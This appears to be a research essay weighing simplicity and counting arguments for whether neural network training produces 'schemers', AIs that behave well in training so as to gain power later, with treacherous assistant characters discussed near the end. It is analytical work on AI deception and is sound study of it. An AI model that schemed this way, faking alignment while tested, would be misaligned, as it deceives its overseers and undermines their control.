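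Pairs with descriptions of about the same length can still differ greatly in likelihood. Under the halving rule, 10 extra bits mean odds of about 1,000 to 1, so a fixed language might strongly favour one of these pairs over another. But the number of extra bits depends on the language. Armstrong and Mindermann note that someone could invent a language in which the right pair has the description "0", and they restrict their result to languages in which the simple conversions are short. The billionfold advantage of the 20-bit goal also depends on the language. A language with a ready-made word for the longer goal could easily remove or reverse a 30-bit difference.

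Their result concerns behaviour, but a network also has internals. In an appendix, they imagine that Alice holds a strong hand at poker and decides to call. She may want to win the money and judge from the cards that Bob's hand is weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and infer from his confidence that his hand is stronger. Her action is the same either way, but we could tell which explanation is right from the algorithm in her head if we knew what its variables stood for. The result shows that a short description of what a network does can't establish that it has a goal, so the premise about a search procedure and a goal needs evidence from the internals. The result doesn't count against finding a goal there.

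### Which kind of simplicity training favours

*Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out that every predictor corresponds to a way of assigning description lengths, so every predictor has some kind of simplicity bias. Belrose and Pope similarly object that if we choose a language that gives short descriptions to likely networks, "simple" just means "likely", and we can no longer rely on our intuitions about which goals are simple. The claim that training favours simplicity therefore needs a measure of simplicity that someone has connected to real training.

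We can measure how simple a program is by counting its bits, but as *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) notes, it is less clear how to measure the complexity of the function that a network computes. One crude method is to count the bits needed to store the weights, which is about 6.5 trillion for Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits per weight. But this number is the same for every network with the same design and precision, whatever it has learned, so we can't use it to tell which of two goals is simpler.

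Musat connects program length to the size of the weights. Developers commonly shrink all the weights slightly after each training step, a technique called weight decay, so training favours networks with small weights. Musat proves that for one kind of network, the smallest total weight that can compute a function approaches

K / log₂ K

where K is the length of the shortest program for that function and the unit depends on the numerical precision of the weights. The formula is exact only in the limit of very long programs. Applied roughly to the earlier example, it gives 408 units for search with the 20-bit goal, 410 for search with the 50-bit goal and 1,400 for the heuristics.

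This is good evidence that training can favour short programs, but the difference between the goals has shrunk to about half a percent. To recover odds of a billion to one, the probability of a network would have to halve with each bit of program length. Musat considered very wide networks with randomly drawn weights and found that such a rule doesn't easily follow. Almost all the networks either had large weights or never produced output. In contrast, *Solomonoff induction* describes work by Mingard and colleagues in which randomly drawn weights did favour functions with short descriptions. Those networks were small, had no loops, and computed functions of yes-or-no inputs.

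Musat's theorem covers only networks that apply the same layers repeatedly, for as many steps as the computation takes, with memory that grows as they run. Standard language models don't loop this way. The theorem also describes the best possible weights without showing that gradient descent finds them.

For networks that don't loop, circuit size may be the more relevant measure. Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, studied residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to a running total, as in a transformer. He defines a measure that reflects how easily one can remove connections from such a network without changing its output much. Minimising this measure while fitting the data is nearly equivalent to finding a small circuit that fits the data. The result applies to hard tasks, where halving the error takes more than four times as many gates. Jacot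 argues that the measured error rates of large language models place language modelling well inside this group.

If Jacot is right, training has a bias closer to "length plus steps" than to length alone. He notes that small circuits and short programs differ when the running time is much longer than the description. A short search that runs for a long time is such a case, so evidence for this bias would weaken the compression argument for search. But minimising Jacot's measure guarantees only that the circuit is no larger than the square of the smallest possible size. If we treat the last column of the speed table as a rough count of gates, the heuristics need 21,000, and the square of that is 441 million, so the bound easily allows the search. Jacot also leaves to future work the proof that gradient descent reaches even an approximate solution.

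His measure favours smooth functions as well as small circuits. Belrose and Pope similarly point out that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, while a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. This is some evidence against schemers, but it is weaker for language models than for most networks. Adding the word "not" to a sentence can completely change what should come next, so a language model has to learn many abrupt changes during pretraining.

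All of these measures compare networks that fit the data equally well. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) also considers networks that fit it differently. The paper treats learning as compression, which minimizes the bits needed to describe the model plus the bits needed to describe the data given the model. An ideal compressor adopts a more complex feature only when the feature saves more bits on the data than it adds to the model. As training data increases, the compressor therefore moves from simple shortcuts to more complex features. On a partly artificial benchmark, neural networks changed features in the same order.

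With 15 trillion tokens of training text, a 5,000-bit search procedure would offset its own length by lowering the loss by a third of a billionth of a bit per token. Almost any machinery that helps prediction would therefore save more bits than it adds, which favours search wherever search helps. But the same calculation does not support a network-wide goal that leaves the predictions unchanged, since such a goal adds bits and saves none. It also gives little reason to expect a shorter goal over a longer one. Shortening the goal by 30 bits saves two trillionths of a bit per token, far less than the random variation in loss between batches of text, so it would probably have no reliable effect on which network gradient descent finds.

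## What counting arguments count

Counting arguments depend on how many goals would lead to the same good behaviour in training, whereas simplicity arguments depend on which goal is shortest. If a thousand different goals would make a network behave well and its developers wanted only one of them, training seems likelier to produce one of the others, even if none of them is especially simple.

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith defines a schemer as an AI that performs well in training in order to gain power later. He says much of his worry about schemers comes from a counting argument. He assumes that the model has goals, that it understands its own training, and that scheming is a good way to pursue long-term goals. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed, self-aware model somewhat more capable than humans, trained by ordinary methods on long and varied tasks. Nobody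 has shown that even his first assumption, that the model has goals, is true of a base model.

### The strict and hazy arguments

Suppose developers reward an AI for collecting gold coins during an episode, roughly the period over which training pushes it to do well. Carlsmith describes four kinds of model that would score highly. The first wants the coins, the second wants something that nearly always accompanies them, and the third wants the reward itself. Each of these three needs a fairly specific goal. The fourth, a schemer, would collect coins only because doing well in training serves a goal that extends beyond the episode. That goal could be almost anything, such as maximizing paperclips, staples or happiness over all time.

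The strict counting argument concludes that training will probably select a schemer, because more schemers than non-schemers score highly. Carlsmith is reluctant to draw this conclusion because doing so treats every individual model as equally likely to come out of training. He compares it to guessing where Bob had dinner. If Bob's town has ten Chinese restaurants, one Mexican and one Thai, the chance that he ate Chinese food is 83% if each restaurant is equally likely and 33% if each cuisine is, but both numbers are wrong if Bob much prefers Mexican food.

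Counting can also leave out how strongly training selects. Almost no arrangement of car parts is a working car, but factories build cars all the time. Carlsmith imagines that there are 2^100 schemer goals for every non-schemer goal. If each step of gradient descent can halve the set of goals still in play, 100 extra steps cancel that advantage, and a very large training run may include more than a million steps. But extra steps won't remove the schemers if both kinds of model get exactly the same score and nothing else about training favours either.

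Carlsmith gives more weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score highly, so without a strong reason to expect otherwise, we should take the possibility seriously. He calls this "unprincipled and informal", but it does give a reason to single out scheming. Carlsmith wouldn't, by default, give significant weight to the possibility that a model behaves well because it wants its developers to get pay rises. He gives scheming more weight because so many different goals could lead to it.

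### Three things to count

Carlsmith counts goals, although he uses "count" loosely to mean a measure, which assigns a size to each set of possibilities. We could instead count functions, each of which specifies an output for every possible input, or weight settings, the different ways of filling in the network's numbers. Many weight settings can compute the same function, and two goals can lead to the same function if no possible input brings them into conflict.

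These counts can give very different odds. As an invented example, take a network with 40 bits of weights, and consider only settings that do perfectly in training. Suppose schemers could have 1,000 goals, which lead to 50 different functions. Each function fixes 30 bits and leaves 10 free, so 2^10 = 1,024 settings compute it. A network that behaves well for its own sake has one possible goal but might carry it out in 10 ways, each fixing 26 bits. A predictor with no goal slot comes in 20 versions, each fixing 20 bits.

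| Kind of network | Goals | Functions | Weight settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemer | 1,000 | 50 | 51,200 |
| Behaves well for its own sake | 1 | 10 | 163,840 |
| Predictor with no goal slot | 0 | 20 | 20,971,520 |
| Schemers' share | 99.9% | 62.5% | 0.24% |

The low figure in the last column follows from the invented bit counts, so it isn't evidence against scheming. If each schemer's function fixed only 16 bits, schemers would account for about 98% of the weight settings.

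The zero in the table also depends on what we count as a goal. A predictor with no goal slot adds nothing to a list of stored goals. But if we list the aims of every character the predictor can write, it might add 10,000 entries, and the schemers' share of goals would fall to about 9%. If we list every reward that fits the predictor's behaviour, the number of entries has no limit. So we can't count a base model's possible goals until we decide what it would mean for the model to have one.

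### Why networks can add

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope apply the same form of argument to a question that experiments have already answered. Their example is a network that Caballero and colleagues trained to add two numbers of up to four digits, using 992 problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. The number of functions from pairs to sums is therefore:

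19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 1.10 × 10^430,100,828

Getting the 992 training problems right leaves the other 99,999,008 answers open:

19,999^99,999,008 ≈ 2.75 × 10^430,096,561

A function picked at random from those that fit the training data would get about 5,000 of the nearly 100 million unseen problems right. Belrose and Pope tried to calculate the share of functions that get more than half of them right, but it was too small for standard high-precision software. If every function that fits the data were equally likely, training would practically never produce a network that can add, yet real networks do learn to add numbers they haven't seen.

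Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues to show that networks can represent the bad functions. Goldstein's group rewarded networks for doing badly on examples outside the training set. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data. Many had weights close to those that ordinary training finds. In one illustration, the bad networks scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing would score 50%, while the network from ordinary training scored 98.5%.

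Counting functions also gives the wrong prediction about network size. According to Belrose and Pope, wider networks usually generalise better. Counting functions implies that they should generalise worse, because they can represent more functions and most of those do badly on new data.

This is strong evidence against giving equal odds to every function that fits the training data, but weaker evidence against the hazy argument. Belrose and Pope parody that argument too. In their parody, memorisation deserves substantial weight because there are many ways to memorise the training data. A defender of the hazy argument can accept this, because it was reasonable to worry, before anyone had trained large networks, that they would only memorise, even if that worry turned out to be mistaken.

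The success of real networks shows that training strongly favours some functions over others, but not whether it favours a schemer or an honest system. A schemer would also add unseen numbers correctly, because correct answers would serve its plan. The evidence would count against schemers only if it linked whatever makes networks generalise to something that schemers lack.

### Equal odds for what?

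Both the strict argument and the parody use the principle of indifference, under which we should give every outcome the same probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. Belrose and Pope point out that it works for dice because people make dice to land on each face equally often. It fails for the angles at which a die could come to rest, since dice almost never stop on a corner.

The principle also gives contradictory answers when we divide the same possibilities differently. In a puzzle by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, a factory makes cubes whose sides can be any length up to one metre. Spreading probability evenly over side length gives a 1/2 chance that a cube's side is under half a metre. Spreading it evenly over the area of a face gives 1/4, and over volume 1/8.

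Deciding how to divide AIs into kinds is no easier. If Carlsmith's four kinds are equally likely, the probability of a schemer is 25%, which matches his own overall estimate only by coincidence. Adding a fifth kind, a model with no goal slot, lowers this to 20%. Counting goals instead of kinds might raise it to almost 100%. But we could also divide the developers' goal into wanting large coins, wanting small coins and so on, which would lower it again.

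Belrose and Pope conclude that we should reject the principle, and that very little reason remains to expect scheming. They put the probability that it will arise spontaneously in future AIs at perhaps 0.1% or less. But rejecting an argument that scheming is likely doesn't show that it is unlikely. Justifying such a low estimate requires evidence that training works against schemers, and they discuss that evidence only briefly.

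Michael Huemer proposes applying the principle only to quantities that explain the others, which would avoid some of these contradictions. For example, if a dial on the factory's machine sets the length of the sides, we should spread the odds over lengths and calculate the odds for volumes from them. If goal realists are right that a goal slot explains a network's behaviour, then under this rule we could count goals but not functions, and the parody about addition would no longer be a fair comparison. We couldn't count goals under this rule if goal reductionists are right.

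In a neural network, the weights are more basic than either goals or functions. Developers draw the starting weights at random from a distribution they choose. Those weights, the training data and the details of the training procedure determine what the network becomes. We already know the distribution of the starting weights, so we don't need a principle of indifference for them, but we don't know how often training produces each kind of network.

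Researchers can count directly, on a small scale, how often training produces a network that steers towards predictable text. They could train 100 small networks on the same text, varying only the starting weights and the order of the data, then test each one for steering. If none steered, the true rate for networks trained that way would probably be below about 3%. The result would cover only behaviour the test can detect, so it would not rule out a schemer that behaved well whenever someone was testing it.

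### Weighted counts

Some commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay defend a different counting argument, which weights goals by their complexity instead of counting them equally. They maintain that earlier arguments already used such weights, which is why those arguments were phrased in terms of "bits" and "complexity". If each extra bit halves a goal's probability, a thousand goals of 30 bits each have about as much total weight as one goal of 20 bits. The number of goals therefore still affects the answer, but a long list of complicated goals may have very little total weight.

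Another commenter asked what counting contributes once we have assigned a probability to each possibility. If a coin lands heads 600 times out of 1,000, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, yet we can be confident that the true value is near 0.6. The reply was that any such calculation multiplies the number of possibilities by their relative probabilities and adds up the results. This is correct, but it means that "most goals are bad" doesn't show that a bad goal is likely until someone defends the probabilities.

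Several commenters, including Hubinger, preferred to count programs or weight settings, and the parody doesn't refute this version of the argument. Suppose a network has 20,000 bits of weights and a rule for addition fixes 2,000 of them, leaving 18,000 free. Memorising the 992 answers fixes roughly 14,000 bits and leaves 6,000. Those 6,000 bits have to cover every way of answering unseen problems, so the rule for addition has about 2^12,000 times as many weight settings as all the memorising networks together. Counting weight settings therefore predicts that networks will learn to add.

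Counting settings might also favour schemers. If a network stores its goal in 50 bits and almost any goal would lead to scheming, up to 2^50 times as many settings produce a schemer as produce a network that needs one particular goal. This is the simplicity argument in another form, and it has the same weakness, because the machinery for scheming could take enough extra bits to cancel the advantage.

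One commenter answered that we can take the abilities to plan and deceive for granted in a powerful AI, so it doesn't matter how unlikely they were to begin with. This is a fair reply if we are asking what goal such a system would have, but it doesn't help us decide whether pretraining produces a system with a goal, because it assumes the part of the answer that is in dispute.

Another critic of counting arguments now thinks his own published theorems about power-seeking count irrelevant things. He considers measuring volume in weight space much better than counting functions, but argues that nobody understands training well enough to estimate what share of that volume belongs to schemers. Any estimate would also have to allow for symmetries in the network. For example, ten neurons in one layer can swap places, along with their connections, in 3,628,800 ways without changing what the network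 computes.

His conclusion is narrower than Belrose and Pope's. He argues that counting gives practically no evidence that pretraining followed by light fine-tuning will produce a schemer, but he excludes systems that developers deliberately train to act autonomously. He also objects to loaded terms such as "reward" and "training selects for". The two sides are closer on base models than they may appear, since one defender of counting arguments also considers deceptive scheming unlikely in models that have had only pretraining.

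Even an accurate measure of volume predicts the result of training only if gradient descent finds functions roughly in proportion to their volume. Some experiments support this for small networks, but a bias that holds for simple functions might not hold for something as complex as a schemer.

### Arguments about the path of training

Counting arguments compare finished models. Carlsmith also discusses two arguments about how training might produce a schemer step by step, so refuting the counting arguments alone doesn't refute his whole case.

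A model could become a schemer in two ways. In the first, it develops an ambitious long-term goal because pursuing that goal happens to produce good results in training. It later learns that developers are training it and starts performing well to protect or advance the goal. In the second, the model's goal is still imperfect when it learns it is being trained, and the easiest way for gradient descent to raise its score is to turn it into a schemer. The number of possible schemers' goals matters here too, because it makes it more likely that one of them is close to the goal the model already has.

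These arguments also have difficulties. Gradient descent moves in small steps, and it may not reach a schemer if a partly developed one scores no better than the original model. Early training also tends to push a model towards goals close to the intended one, because at that stage the model has to score well without scheming.

Carlsmith reports a further problem, which he credits to Katja Grace. Counting arguments say that many goals could lead to scheming, because a schemer performs equally well whatever its goal. But if the goal makes no difference to performance, nothing stops further training from changing it, say from making paperclips to making staples. A model that expected this would have less reason to scheme to protect its goal, unless it was content for a system with different goals to gain power.

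Neither path applies easily to pretraining. Both start with a model that already pursues a goal, and pretraining scores one prediction at a time on text that the model can't influence. Both paths are more relevant to reinforcement learning on long tasks, where a lasting goal might improve the score.

### What can be counted for a base model

We can count the ways a model could continue text outside its training data without deciding whether it has a goal. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible contexts of ten tokens. A training set of 15 trillion tokens can contain at most 1.5 × 10^13 of them, or about one in 7 × 10^36. Most of the rest are gibberish, but the sensible ones still vastly outnumber those in the training set. The training data therefore don't determine how the model behaves in a huge range of situations, and a low loss doesn't guarantee that it behaves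 well in them.

This count supports concern about unexpected behaviour, but not about a hidden aim. Suppose there are 100 unfamiliar contexts with two possible continuations each, and one continuation in each pair would serve a particular aim. There are 2^100 ways to choose a continuation for every context, and only one of them serves the aim every time. If all of them were equally likely, the chance of a model consistently serving the aim would be 1 in 2^100. But the conclusion that a persistent aim is unlikely is no more reliable than the opposite one, because treating all functions as equally likely also gave the wrong answer about addition. To predict which continuations a model will choose, we need to know how it generalises.

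We can also count the characters that are consistent with a prompt, as long as we weight them by how well they fit and how common they are in similar text. Suppose a prompt shows an AI answering questions politely, and 1% of such openings in the training text come from stories in which the AI later betrays its user. A good predictor should then give the treacherous character a weight of about 1%. Dividing that character into a thousand villains, each with a different plan, would not change the total weight.

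If a million conversations like this one went on long enough, about 10,000 would contain a treacherous AI. This weighted count suggests a risk that harmful characters will sometimes appear, even when the prompt looks harmless. But those characters would want different things, so the count isn't evidence that the network has a lasting aim of its own.

Fine-tuning changes these weights. We can treat each fine-tuning example as evidence about who the assistant is. If the treacherous character is 0.9 times as likely as an honest assistant to write each example, then 100 examples cut its odds by a factor of about 38,000. A villain that imitates the honest assistant perfectly in every example would keep its original odds, so good examples alone can't remove it. Bad examples can also raise a villain's odds, as the insecure code seems to have done in Betley and colleagues' experiment.

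Counting characters therefore gives reason to worry that fine-tuning an assistant could make a harmful character the one users usually meet, which is a more serious risk than a villain who appears occasionally. Developers would estimate this risk from how often each character appears in the pretraining text and how well it fits the fine-tuning examples, not from how many goals a villain could have.
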